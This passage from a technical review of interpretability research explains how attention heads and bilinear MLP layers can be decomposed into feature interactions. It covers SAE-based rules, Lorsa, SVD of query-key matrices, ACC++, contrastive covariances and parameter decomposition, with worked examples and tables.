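The masked table describes where heads attend, but not what they write into the residual stream. Dan Friedman and colleagues at Princeton tried to cover both in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, also using GPT-2 small. They trained a separate SAE with 2,048 features on the output of each of the model's 144 heads, and used an existing SAE with 24,576 features for each head's input.

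Two numbers then determine how input features affect an output feature. The value score of a key feature says how much the output feature rises when the head attends to a token with that key feature. The attention score of a query–key pair is the same weight as in the earlier formulas. From these, Friedman and colleagues define three types of rules:

- **Skip-gram rules** raise the output feature when a pattern is present. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" makes "English" more likely.
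- **Absence rules** lower it. If the city is Montreal, "speaks" should *not* lead to "English".
- **Counting rules** depend on how often something occurs. One feature in the first layer is active on the word "games", and tends to be more active if the word has already appeared several times.

The input dictionary allows about 604 million query–key pairs per head. To reduce this number, the researchers took the 100 key features with the highest value scores for a given output feature, and for each of them the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. They first ranked these 10,000 candidate pairs by the product of the two scores. They also ranked them by giving each pair a mask value and measuring how sensitive the output feature is to that value on a small set of texts. This second method resembles Wynroe and Sharkey's mask without the second round of training.

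To test a list of skip-gram rules, they predicted that the output feature would be active whenever at least one of the listed pairs appeared in the text. They did this for 100 features of every head. About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well. The sensitivity ranking found more of the true activations with fewer rules, but it also gave more false alarms. In higher layers, the predictions were generally worse and needed more rules.

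A feature that needs a hundred rules can be simpler than it sounds. One first-layer feature needs little more than a single pair, "If" followed by "then". Another, active in texts about cars, combines keys such as "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck" with queries such as "sober", "cruise" and "seat". Three near-synonyms on one side and three related words on the other already make nine rules, but a person could summarise them in one sentence. As in the earlier contrast between sparsity and low rank, counting pairs makes the feature seem more complicated than it is.

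Covering the whole model would still take about 29 million rules, at 100 rules for each of the 295,000 output features. If Wynroe and Sharkey's range held in all 12 layers, their method would leave only 300,000 to 610,000 entries. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because the same query–key pair can appear in the rules of many output features, and the Princeton team's input dictionary is ten times as large. But they show that the number of interactions needed depends greatly on what one wants to explain.

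The test was also easy, because the positive examples were the texts on which a feature was most active and the negative examples were random texts on which it was inactive. Random texts rarely come close to matching a rule, so the test rarely penalizes a rule for being too broad. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that reducing each activation to "on" or "off" discards information. A list that predicts no activations gets a perfect precision score by definition, which inflates the precision of very short lists.

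Rules are harder to read in layers after the first. Input features in the first layer correspond to tokens, so a rule there is a pattern of words. In later layers, each feature in a rule needs its own description. One could build these descriptions from the rules of the layer below, but they would get longer with every layer and would leave out what the intervening MLP layers do.

### When a missing word matters

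Near misses matter most for absence rules. One output feature is active at the end of web addresses, and its leading rule is "://" followed by "com". But if "twitter" appears in the text, the feature is suppressed. The numbers show how:

| Key token | Value score | Attention score with "com" |
|---|---|---|
| "://" | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| "twitter" | −0.007 | 0.097 |

"twitter" has almost no direct effect on the output feature. It suppresses the feature by drawing attention away from "://". Someone who looked only at the texts that activate the feature would probably conclude that it detects web addresses, and miss the exception for "twitter".

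To find such distractors, Friedman and colleagues took the best key and query feature for each output feature, then searched for another key feature with a higher attention score and a negative value score. In the first layer, they found one for more than a quarter of features according to the paper's abstract, and more than a third according to its introduction. The share grows in higher layers, and over the whole model most features with skip-gram rules have a distractor.

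This criterion is weak on its own. With 24,576 key features to choose from, one may well satisfy both conditions by chance, and it may never occur in texts that match the rule it supposedly disrupts. Wynroe and Sharkey raise this objection to reading raw weights. Two further checks are more informative. First, 5% to 25% of texts that match the leading skip-gram rule also contain the distractor, and the output feature is less active in them on average. Second, for first-layer features, when the researchers inserted a word at the start of matching texts to trigger the distractor, the output feature became less active, and more copies of the word reduced its activity further.

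So distractors have an effect, but only on a minority of the texts where a rule applies. A list of skip-gram rules can therefore predict a feature well on average and still give a wrong account of what the feature represents.

### Replacing the heads themselves

Both counts take the model's own heads as given, but a behaviour may span several heads and a head may have several unrelated behaviours. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with features that share dimensions. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to undo it in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* by training a replacement for the whole attention layer, called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention). Anthropic's team had tried a similar wide layer and found some interpretable heads, as it reported on the Transformer Circuits Thread.

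A Lorsa layer has hundreds of times as many heads as the original attention layer, but each is much simpler on the output side. Each head reads a single number from each earlier token, averages these numbers using its attention weights, and writes the result along a single direction. At each token, only the most active heads contribute to the output. The layer learns to match the original layer's output from the same input.

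| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate query–key matrices in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |

Many of the new heads are narrower versions of known ones. An induction head continues a repeated phrase, for example by predicting "Potter" after "Harry" if "Harry Potter" appeared earlier. In Pythia, He and colleagues found a Lorsa head that does this only for the word "you". It draws almost equally on two of the original heads, both induction heads. They also recovered heads that predict the next item in a series, and heads that attend to the first token by default. In the ICLR version of the paper, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also report induction heads that work on characters instead of whole tokens.

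The clearest example is arithmetic. When Llama reads "36+62=", three Lorsa heads carry information about the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Another three heads do the same for 62.

He and colleagues also measured how many original heads it takes to account for 90% of each Lorsa head in Pythia. About half of the Lorsa heads needed only one, about a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. If Lorsa has found the right units, this agrees with the earlier evidence from multi-token transcoders. But the Lorsa layer leaves about 11% of the variance in the original output unexplained, and most of its heads are inactive.

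### What Lorsa leaves unexplained

Lorsa simplifies what a head reads and writes much more than how it decides where to attend. Each query–key matrix has as many dimensions as in the original model, 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama, and the same number of Lorsa heads share it. Lorsa also has eight times as many of these matrices as the original model. He and colleagues consider the sharing a significant limitation, because heads that share a matrix may not be independent, and some of the groups have no obvious theme.

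Lorsa learns something new on the query–key side. Fixing the new matrices to the original model's weights left 12.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11.2% when they started from those weights and were allowed to change. The small difference suggests that the original attention patterns would do almost as well.

To find which features direct a Lorsa head's attention, He and colleagues removed one feature at a time from the query or key side and measured how much the attention pattern changed. For the "you" head, the important query features identify the current token, such as "with" or "thank", and the important key features mark a "you" and the token before it. These results are easy to understand, but removing single features does not show which query feature works with which key feature. The later tool for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia partly fills this gap by listing the top single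 features and the top pairs for each Lorsa head, but the list does not show how many pairs it would take to account for the head's attention.

He and colleagues would have preferred query–key matrices with just one dimension, but performance dropped sharply whenever they used fewer dimensions than the original heads had, even with the same total number of parameters. They tentatively suggest that some behaviours need many dimensions. Even the "you" head has to match "with" to "with" and "thank" to "thank", and a general induction head has to match every token to itself. A table of these matches is sparse but has a high rank, so it would be a hard case for methods that look for a few strong directions, such as the one in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*. However, the experiment gave every head in the layer the same number of dimensions, so a minority of heads that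 need all 64 could have caused the drop, and the result doesn't show that most heads need many dimensions.

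## Low-rank directions in query and key weights

A larger dictionary gives more feature pairs to explain. But a GPT-2 head compares queries and keys in only 64 dimensions, so its score can be written exactly as a sum of 64 terms. Researchers at Boston University, Harvard and the interpretability company Goodfire have each tried to explain attention with a few directions taken from the model itself, without training an SAE. Having fewer terms is only useful if a person can say what each direction stands for.

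### A score as 64 terms

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a head's query–key matrix as a sum of rank-one terms. Term $m$ has a query direction $u_m$, a key direction $v_m$ and a strength $\sigma_m$, called the singular value. The score then splits in the same way:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{m=1}^{64} \sigma_m\,(u_m \cdot x_q)\,(v_m \cdot x_k)$$

A term is large only if the query token has a large component along $u_m$ and the key token has a large component along $v_m$. All the query directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are all the key directions. Here is a made-up head with three terms:

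| Term | Singular value | Query component | Key component | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

The score is 6, and nearly all of it comes from term 2, although term 1 is four times as strong in the weights. So we can't tell from the weights alone which terms matter for a given pair of tokens.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, split GPT-2 small's attention scores this way on 256 prompts from the indirect-object task. Each prompt names two people, such as Mary and John, and stops where John is about to give something to someone, so the correct next word is "Mary". To separate signal from noise, they set aside the largest group of terms that adds up to zero or less. In the example, terms 1 and 3 cancel, which leaves only term 2. In GPT-2 small, the rule usually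 left 20 terms or fewer, often just two or three.

This rule can make a score look simpler than it is. If the three contributions were 6, 5 and −5, the rule would still keep only the 6, although removing either of the others would change the score almost as much. Franco and Crovella also traced only cases where a head puts more than half of its attention on a single token other than the first token, which is where a simple reason seems most likely.

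The surviving terms depended on the prompt, which made them useful for tracing. By checking which earlier heads had written into the surviving directions, the researchers could recover much of the known circuit for the task from a single run of the model.

### When singular vectors line up with features

The definition of the SVD doesn't require singular vectors to mean anything. Singular vectors are also perpendicular, so they seem like a bad fit for features in superposition, which overlap. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Crovella and Carson Loughridge asked when singular vectors should coincide with features.

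One extension of the toy model of superposition added an attention head. The model had to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, and the head had to attend whenever one feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. The features formed ten opposed pairs without the head, but adding it made the two features that mattered for attention perpendicular to all the others. The query–key matrix had one large singular value, whose query and key directions matched the two features.

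A theorem in the paper partly explains this. If a head should respond to exactly one feature pair, training leads to a rank-one matrix. If all the features are spread evenly over the space, the matrix's directions match the pair's features exactly. Otherwise, the directions tilt to compensate for correlations between features. In a test with features about as unevenly spread as GPT-2's, the average cosine similarity between singular vectors and features was still above 0.75.

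The alignment also held for 20 pairs at once, in a model with 100 features and 50 dimensions. But the researchers had given each pair a different target strength. When two singular values are equal, the SVD does not determine their directions, because any rotation of the two within their shared plane fits equally well. A head that matches many tokens to themselves with the same strength, as a general induction head might, would therefore have no preferred directions to interpret. In the main experiments, the head also had at least as many dimensions as relevant features. When there were more relevant features than dimensions, some features had to share directions, though most singular vectors still matched a feature.

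Nobody knows the true features in real models, so the researchers test a consequence of alignment. If a few relevant features are present, a few terms should dominate the attention score. Since the softmax depends only on differences between scores, the researchers split the gap between the attended token's score and the average score of the other tokens into such terms. In the toy model, the split is sparse only if a relevant feature pair is present, and it was sparser with one such pair than with two.

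Sparsity also rose during training in Pythia-160M, though not every head became sparse. By the end, one to four terms were typically enough to reach the full gap on an indirect-object prompt. This count also ignores negative terms that other positive terms cancel.

The best evidence comes from a control that Wynroe and Sharkey's count of masked pairs lacked. Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values, which gives a matrix of the same rank and overall strength, eliminated the rise in sparsity. The largest contributions also often came from terms with some of the smallest singular values, so the sparsity isn't a by-product of a few dominant directions in the weights. Training has made these particular directions fit what the tokens contain, at least in heads that are part of a known circuit.

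### Biases and rotary positions

The formula so far omits the biases and rotations that many models apply to queries and keys. GPT-2 adds a bias vector to every query and key, Gemma rotates them by an angle that depends on the token's position (rotary position embedding, or RoPE), and Pythia does both. With rotation, the score depends on the distance between the tokens, so a head seems to need a different query–key matrix, and a different SVD, for every distance.

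The 2024 paper handled biases by adding an extra coordinate, always 1, to each token vector. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses a tidier solution that changes the vectors instead of the matrix.

Take the bias first. The query weights $W_Q$ compress a vector with hundreds of dimensions into 64. As long as $W_Q$ has full rank, every vector in the small space is the image of some vector in the large one. There is therefore a shift $c_q$ with $W_Q c_q = b_Q$, and adding it before the compression has the same effect as adding the bias $b_Q$ afterwards. For example, if the weights simply kept the first two of three coordinates, a bias of (1, 0) would be the same as an initial shift of (1, 0, 0). With a similar shift for the key, the score is

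$$(x_q + c_q)^\top W_{QK}\,(x_k + c_k)$$

Rotation works in the same way. If $R_q$ is the rotation for the query's position, the map $M_q = W_Q^{+} R_q W_Q$, where $W_Q^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W_Q$, changes the large vector so that compressing it gives the rotated query. With both a bias and rotation, the score becomes

$$\big(M_q(x_q + c_q)\big)^\top W_{QK}\,\big(M_k(x_k + c_k)\big)$$

The matrix in the middle is now the same for all positions, so each head needs only one SVD. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View*, a blog post on the method, translates or rotates first and projects afterwards. This method relies on the weight matrices being far enough from losing a dimension for the pseudoinverse to be accurate. The post checks this using each matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. All the condition numbers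 were below 1,000 in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, and most were much lower.

This simplifies the bookkeeping but doesn't remove the dependence on position. The same word now has different components along the singular vectors at different positions, because $M_q$ rotates its vector by an amount that depends on position. In a model with rotary position embeddings, a direction can therefore represent "a name" regardless of position only if the rotation hardly affects that direction.

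### Tracing signals with ACC++

ACC++ builds on this fixed matrix to trace which parts of a model caused a head to attend where it did. It starts with one head that attends strongly from one token to another. The residual stream at the query token is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of earlier heads and MLP layers. ACC++ projects each of these outputs onto each of the head's singular vectors. Each pair of a component and a singular vector is a candidate signal, and a head in GPT-2's last layer has about 9,000 of them.

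Integrated Gradients then estimates how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight. ACC++ applies it after the softmax, so a candidate gets credit only for raising the chosen token's score relative to the others. ACC++ then removes the highest-ranked candidates one at a time until the attention weight falls below a threshold, and keeps the removed candidates as the explanation. For the indirect-object task, the threshold was 2.5 times an even share of the attention, or about 17% with 15 tokens. ACC++ does the same for the key side. Repeating these steps for the earlier heads gives a graph for the whole prompt.

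The graphs are much smaller than those of ACC, an earlier version that chose components and directions separately and approximated the softmax with a linear function. The table gives averages for the indirect-object task, along with the share of signals that were interpretable.

| Model | Edges with ACC | Edges with ACC++ | Interpretable signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
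| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

Most signals used one singular direction. Removing the signals also changed the model's performance on the task much more than removing random ones did. The search finds a set of signals whose removal breaks the attention, but it doesn't test whether those signals alone would produce it, so the 154 edges are not a full account of what the heads compute.

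The last column gives the results of the closest thing to a test of whether a direction has a single meaning. For about 13,000 to 22,000 signals per model, Franco and colleagues collected the token pairs in ordinary text that activated each signal most. One language model wrote a short description, and another judged which contexts fitted it from a mix of top and random contexts. A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted the description reliably more often for the top contexts than for the random ones.

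That is a low bar, as the researchers note, because it separates signal from noise but doesn't measure how good a description is. In Gemma, the median description fitted 80% of the top contexts, but its precision was only 58%, so the judge often accepted random contexts too. The median accuracy was 60% in Gemma and 70% in GPT-2, compared with 76% reported elsewhere for SAE features. It is worrying that the largest of the three models did worst, with more than two thirds of its signals having no description that passed even this test.

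Naming directions instead of whole heads seems useful. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) describes a head that one would normally label a "Halloween head", but some of its singular vectors relate to position. The SVD can separate these roles. This shows that a head can have several meanings, but it doesn't show that each of its directions has only one.

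ACC++ also gives some evidence on how far short explanations of single prompts combine into a general account of a task. In GPT-2, the graphs for the indirect-object task fell into two clusters, depending on which name came first. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a signal into "Kelly" whose automatic description is "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes the same signal into "to", and a later head attends from "to" to "Kelly". When the correct name comes first in the sentence, it isn't the second item in a pair, and the same later head relies on vaguer signals about parallel structure.

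Pythia's graphs clustered by the wording of the sentence instead. In mGPT, a multilingual model, they clustered first by sentence template and then by language, although the components were largely the same across the four languages. So even for one narrow task, a model uses more signals than any single graph shows, and a list compiled from English prompts may miss some of the signals used in French.

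### Contrasting matching and mismatching keys

The SVD of a head's weights gives directions that the researcher must then interpret. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Andrew Lee and colleagues at Harvard instead start from a property they suspect a head uses and look for the directions that represent it.

1. Collect many queries $q$, each with two keys. The key $k^+$ matches the query in the chosen property and the key $k^-$ does not. Everything else about the two keys should be the same.
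2. Average the outer product of query and key over all the matching cases, which gives a matrix $C^+$. Do the same for the mismatching cases to get $C^-$. An entry of $C^+$ is large if one query coordinate and one key coordinate tend to be large together.
3. Subtract: $\Delta C = C^+ - C^-$. Whatever the two cases have in common cancels.
4. Take the SVD of $\Delta C$ and count how many singular values it takes to reach 99% of the sum of their squares. This number is the rank of the property. The corresponding singular vectors span its subspace, one on the query side and one on the key side.

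For a simple case, suppose queries and keys have two coordinates, and the property is the sign of the first, which is always 1 or −1. Matching keys share the query's sign and mismatching keys have the opposite one, so the first entry is 1 in $C^+$ and −1 in $C^-$. Any correlation between the second coordinates is the same in both. Therefore

$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & c \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & c \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

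which has rank one and points along the first coordinate.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on heads where they knew the answer. A single head received 16 items, each with a label and two hidden variables, and a selector that shared both hidden variables with one of the items. The head had to attend to that item and output its label. The researchers varied how many dimensions each hidden variable had, and the method found the right numbers as long as the two variables together needed fewer dimensions than the head had. Swapping two items' coordinates in both recovered subspaces moved all the attention from one item to the other, while swaps in random subspaces of the same size moved much less.

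When the variables needed more dimensions than were available, the head stored them in shared dimensions (superposition), and the method no longer recovered the right ranks. This is a serious limit, since one expects superposition in a real model. A subtler problem appeared when there were more than enough dimensions. The head split each hidden variable into its independent coordinates and handled each one separately, but the method still returned the variable as a single subspace because that was the property the researchers had asked about. The method can therefore show that a subspace carries a property, but not that the model treats that property as a single unit.

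### Categories and boxes in Llama and Qwen

Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. Some heads in these models act as filters. When a prompt lists several items and asks for the fruits, for example, these heads attend to the fruits. For each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries), $\Delta C$ had rank one, so five directions covered all the categories. When the researchers swapped the coordinates of two items in this five-dimensional subspace, much of the attention moved to an item from the wrong category. Some attention stayed on the original item, so the head must also use directions that the method missed.

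The swaps are better evidence than the rank of one. If every prompt in a set asks for fruits, the queries are all likely to be nearly the same vector, and multiplying a nearly constant query by any mixture of keys gives a matrix close to rank one whatever the head does. Varying only the category is also hard in real text. Fruits differ from vehicles in many other ways, so the "fruit" direction may include being edible, small or natural.

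The second case concerns how a model keeps track of which things belong together. Each prompt describes nine objects in nine boxes and ends with a question about where one of them is, such as the jam. Earlier researchers had found that models use at least two cues to answer. With the order cue, the model looks for the second box if the jam was the second object. With the lexical cue, it looks for the box that goes with the word "jam".

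Lee and colleagues isolated order by always asking about the same object but shuffling its place in the list. They isolated the word by changing which object the question was about and comparing the boxes of the original and the replacement. Nine heads attended to the correct box often enough to study. The order subspace usually had rank two or three, and the lexical subspace had rank nine or ten.

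These ranks are more informative than the ones for categories, because the queries differ. Nine places in a list could have taken up more than three directions, so the head seems to store order in a compact form. The order subspace also worked on objects not used to construct it. Swapping coordinates in either subspace moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping them in both moved most of it. Swapping coordinates in random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect.

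As with the SVD, the score splits into a part for each subspace, plus a remainder. In the paper's example, neither cue explains the whole score, and each also gives some weight to a wrong box. If the two subspaces overlap, the split is partly arbitrary, because the shared part goes to whichever one the researcher subtracts first.

The nine or ten directions in the lexical subspace together encode which object is in question, and no single direction has a particular meaning. For this head, "the query's object matches the key's object" is a good short description, but neither a list of feature pairs nor a list of singular vectors would show it directly. However, somebody has to think of the property before using the method, so it can't list everything a head responds to or count the interactions.

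### Splitting the weights into parts

VPD, which Goodfire published in May 2026, is an attempt at such an inventory for a whole model. The name stands for adversarial parameter decomposition. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied it to a language model they had trained themselves, with four layers and six heads per layer. They wrote each of its 24 weight matrices as a sum of rank-one parts:

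$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Part $c$ takes the component of its input along $V_c$ and outputs a multiple of $U_c$. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this to an SVD, with two differences. There can be more parts than the matrix has dimensions, so the directions need not be perpendicular, and features in superposition can each have their own part. VPD also selects the parts by their effect on the model's final output, whereas an SVD depends only on the matrix. With a small correction term, the parts sum exactly to the matrix.

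Training encourages parts that are rarely needed. A second network takes the model's activations as input and assigns every part a *causal importance* between 0 and 1 at every token. A part with importance 0 can be removed at that token, fully or partly, without changing the model's output, while a part with importance 1 has to stay. The training loss penalises high importances and any change in the output when parts with low assigned importance are weakened or removed.

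The result was about 10,000 live parts for the whole model, and on average 205 of them mattered at any one token. Allowing up to four times as many parts did not increase the number in use, whereas SAEs and transcoders tend to split their features further when the dictionary grows. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to count interactions.

### Why every combination has to work

Removing all the unimportant parts at once would be too weak a test, because parts can cancel, like the paired terms that Wynroe and Sharkey's mask could delete. Suppose that on some input part A adds 3 to an activation and part B subtracts 3:

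| Share of A kept | Share of B kept | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1.5 |

The weak test checks only the second row. VPD requires the output to be preserved in every row, including those with partial removals, so it must treat both parts as important on this input.

In a more extreme example, one could invent a separate part for every text in the training data, design it to produce exactly the right output for that text, and declare it the only important part there. Keeping only that part would then give the right output, but the parts would form a lookup table that has nothing to do with how the model works. The stricter test rejects this solution because switching on a few of the other parts would ruin the output.

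The same requirement allows explanations to be combined. If one set of parts explains the model's behaviour on one prompt and another set explains its behaviour on a second, the union of the two sets should still explain both, because the extra parts are harmless. The shifting graphs of ACC++ are not guaranteed to combine in this way.

At a typical token, almost 9,800 parts can be kept or removed, so even without partial removal there are about $2^{9800}$ combinations, too many to check. An earlier form of the method sampled combinations at random. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that under this sampling, unimportant parts may switch on arbitrarily during training, while important ones always stay on. Because random samples rarely include the worst combination, VPD also runs an adversary, which starts from some combination of removals and repeatedly adjusts it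 in the direction that changes the output most. If the output stays nearly the same under the worst combination the adversary finds, it should do so under most others too.

So far it has withstood only weak attacks. The table shows the output's KL divergence from the original model's output as the adversary took more steps.

| Adversary's steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
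| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Even without an adversary, removing parts makes the model worse at predicting text. With random removals, it does about as well as it did after 27% of its training, and with only the clearly important parts kept, about as well as after 8%. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough, but they doubt that perfect robustness would be desirable, because an adversary can combine tiny amounts of interference from thousands of parts that really are irrelevant.

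One case study shows how much the number of parts needed depends on the criterion. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Six parts are enough to reproduce this prediction, and they raise the probability to 0.895. They form two pathways, one carrying the information that "princess" is female and the other responding to the verb "lost". But when the adversary can bring back any mixture of the other parts, the probability falls below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 parts, and the probability under attack was then 0.443. The six parts are a readable summary of why "her" is likely, but they leave out everything that suppresses other predictions. Any method that looks for the smallest sufficient set is liable to leave this out too.

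### Query–key pairs that span several heads

Applied to attention, VPD splits the query weights and the key weights separately, and a query part $c$ interacts with a key part $c'$. The head's query–key matrix becomes

$$W_{QK}^h = \sum_{c,c'} V_{Q,c}\,\big(U_{Q,c}^h \cdot U_{K,c'}^h\big)\,V_{K,c'}^\top$$

All heads in the layer share the directions $V$ that the parts read. Only the number in brackets depends on the head, and also on the distance between the tokens when rotary positions are included. One pair of parts can therefore affect attention in several heads at once. This is consistent with the evidence from Haiku and Lorsa that attention behaviours often don't line up with individual heads.

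The second layer, which Bushnaq and colleagues call layer 1, has only 15 live query parts and 48 live key parts. These form 720 possible pairs for all six heads together, slightly fewer than the 768 terms that separate SVDs would give. The live parts give every head's query–key matrix a rank of at most 15, although the head's size would allow 128. Lorsa's heads, by contrast, got worse whenever they had fewer dimensions than the originals. However, this result comes from one layer of a small model, the layer with by far the fewest live parts, and the decomposition reproduces the model imperfectly.

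The most common query part, number 316, is important on 97% of tokens, and the most common key part, number 329, on nearly 100%. Together they make heads attend to the previous token or other recent ones. In several heads, including the one best known for this behaviour, their interaction is strongest at short distances and weak or negative further back. Removing query part 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other single query part did not.

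The heads that share this behaviour seem to copy somewhat different information, which would explain why the model uses more than one. But the evidence for this is weak, because the subspaces they read from overlap about as little as random subspaces would.

Query part 316 also interacts with key part 119, which is important on 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets and line breaks, but also words such as "the" and "and". This pair directs attention to the most recent boundary in the text. The heads differ in range, with one attending many tokens back and others only a few. The evidence for this pair is the interaction strengths and the attention they produce on example texts. There is no removal experiment like the one for recent tokens.

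In both cases one side of the pair is nearly always active and acts much like the query-side bias in Haiku. Query part 308 is more selective and responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs. It interacts with one key part for "it" and with another that responds most to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Part 308 is strongly active on most such verbs but usually only becomes important after one of these words, as in "there is" or "it seems". The detector is crude, because a verb late in a text may attend to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence.

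Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes a good part as one that the model needs only for a specific role. Some parts come close to this. When a language model had to spot the odd one out among a part's examples, it did about as well as with transcoder features, once the researchers ignored very low importances. But one MLP part in the princess example responds to both female names and scientific text, and part 316 has no specific role of its own. It helps the model attend to recent tokens when paired with one part and to punctuation when paired with another, so one has to interpret each pair at a given distance to know what part 316 does.

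## Bilinear MLPs and the sentiment negation circuit

Most methods for attention rely on the fact that an attention score, before the softmax, is an exact sum over pairs. MLP layers contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but an ordinary MLP layer has no such sum, because each hidden unit applies a nonlinear function to its input. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed building models without this function so that researchers could read the interactions directly from the weights. Pearce and colleagues then tried this on image classifiers and small language models.

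### Why an ordinary MLP has no table of pairs

Suppose a hidden unit computes ReLU(a + b + c − 2), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and the features a, b and c are each 0 or 1. The unit is active only if all three features are present. No sum of terms that each involve just two features can reproduce this, so a table of feature pairs could not represent the unit's behavior.

Sharkey describes the general problem by writing a ReLU layer as $m(x) \odot Wx$, where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and $m(x)$ has a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The second factor is linear and easy to decompose, but finding $m(x)$ requires running the layer, which is the computation to be explained. A bilinear layer replaces $m(x)$ with a linear function of the input. Each active feature therefore adds a contribution to both factors, and the product of the two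 factors is a sum over pairs of active features.

Sharkey hoped that this would also help with superposition. A network might represent far too many features to list, but one could still understand how a layer builds them from a smaller set. The note contains no experiments, so it doesn't test this idea.

### From two readings to a tensor

In matrix form, hidden unit $a$ of a bilinear layer is

$$(w_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x) = x^\top (w_a v_a^\top)\, x$$

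The matrix in brackets is the unit's interaction matrix, and its rank is one. An output direction $u$ usually draws on many units. If unit $a$ writes along the vector $p_a$, the layer's output along $u$ is

$$x^\top Q\, x, \qquad Q = \sum_a (u\cdot p_a)\, w_a v_a^\top$$

The entries for $(i,j)$ and $(j,i)$ both multiply $x_ix_j$, so only their sum matters. One can therefore replace $Q$ with its symmetric part, $\tfrac12(Q + Q^\top)$, which splits the weight for each pair evenly between its two entries.

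Stacking one such matrix for each output coordinate gives a third-order tensor, a three-dimensional array with an entry for every combination of one output and two inputs. For an MLP layer that reads and writes 512 dimensions and has 2,048 hidden units, the tensor has 134 million entries, all determined by the layer's 3.1 million weights. Building the whole tensor is unnecessary, because the matrix for one direction $u$ has only 262,144 entries. If the layer has biases, appending a constant 1 to the input lets the tensor also cover the effects of single features.

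The formula can pair whole vectors as well as single coordinates. In a one-layer transformer, the MLP's input is the token embedding plus the output of each attention head. Sharkey substituted this sum into the formula and got separate terms for the embedding paired with itself, the embedding paired with a head, and one head paired with another. The 2021 framework by Elhage and colleagues had left out MLP layers because it had no such expansion for them.

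### Squared projections instead of pairs

A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and perpendicular eigenvectors $e_i$ of length one, and it equals the sum of all the $\lambda_i e_i e_i^\top$. The output along $u$ is therefore

$$x^\top Q\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i\cdot x)^2$$

Each term depends only on the input's component along $e_i$, so different eigenvectors don't interact. Keeping the terms whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value gives the best approximation of $Q$ for a given rank.

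For a small example, take a unit with readings $x_1$ and $x_2$, so that its output is $x_1x_2$. Its interaction matrix and the symmetric part are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The symmetric matrix has eigenvalues 0.5 and −0.5, with eigenvectors $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The output is therefore

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$$

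| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Positive term | Negative term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6.25 | −0.25 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.25 | −2.25 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.25 | −6.25 | −6 |

When only one input is present, the two terms are equally large and cancel. A table with a single pair has thus become two eigenvectors, neither of which stands for $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone. One can also go in the other direction. If one eigenvalue is $\lambda$, another is $-\mu$, and the input's components along their eigenvectors are $s$ and $t$, then

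$$\lambda s^2 - \mu t^2 = (\sqrt\lambda\, s + \sqrt\mu\, t)(\sqrt\lambda\, s - \sqrt\mu\, t)$$

The combined contribution of two eigenvectors with eigenvalues of opposite sign always equals the product of two linear functions of the input, and these functions may be easier to interpret than the eigenvectors.

### What the researcher has to know first

The right analysis depends on which meaningful directions the researcher already has:

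| Known directions | Analysis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output features | Rewrite the tensor in terms of features | A weight for each output feature and pair of input features |
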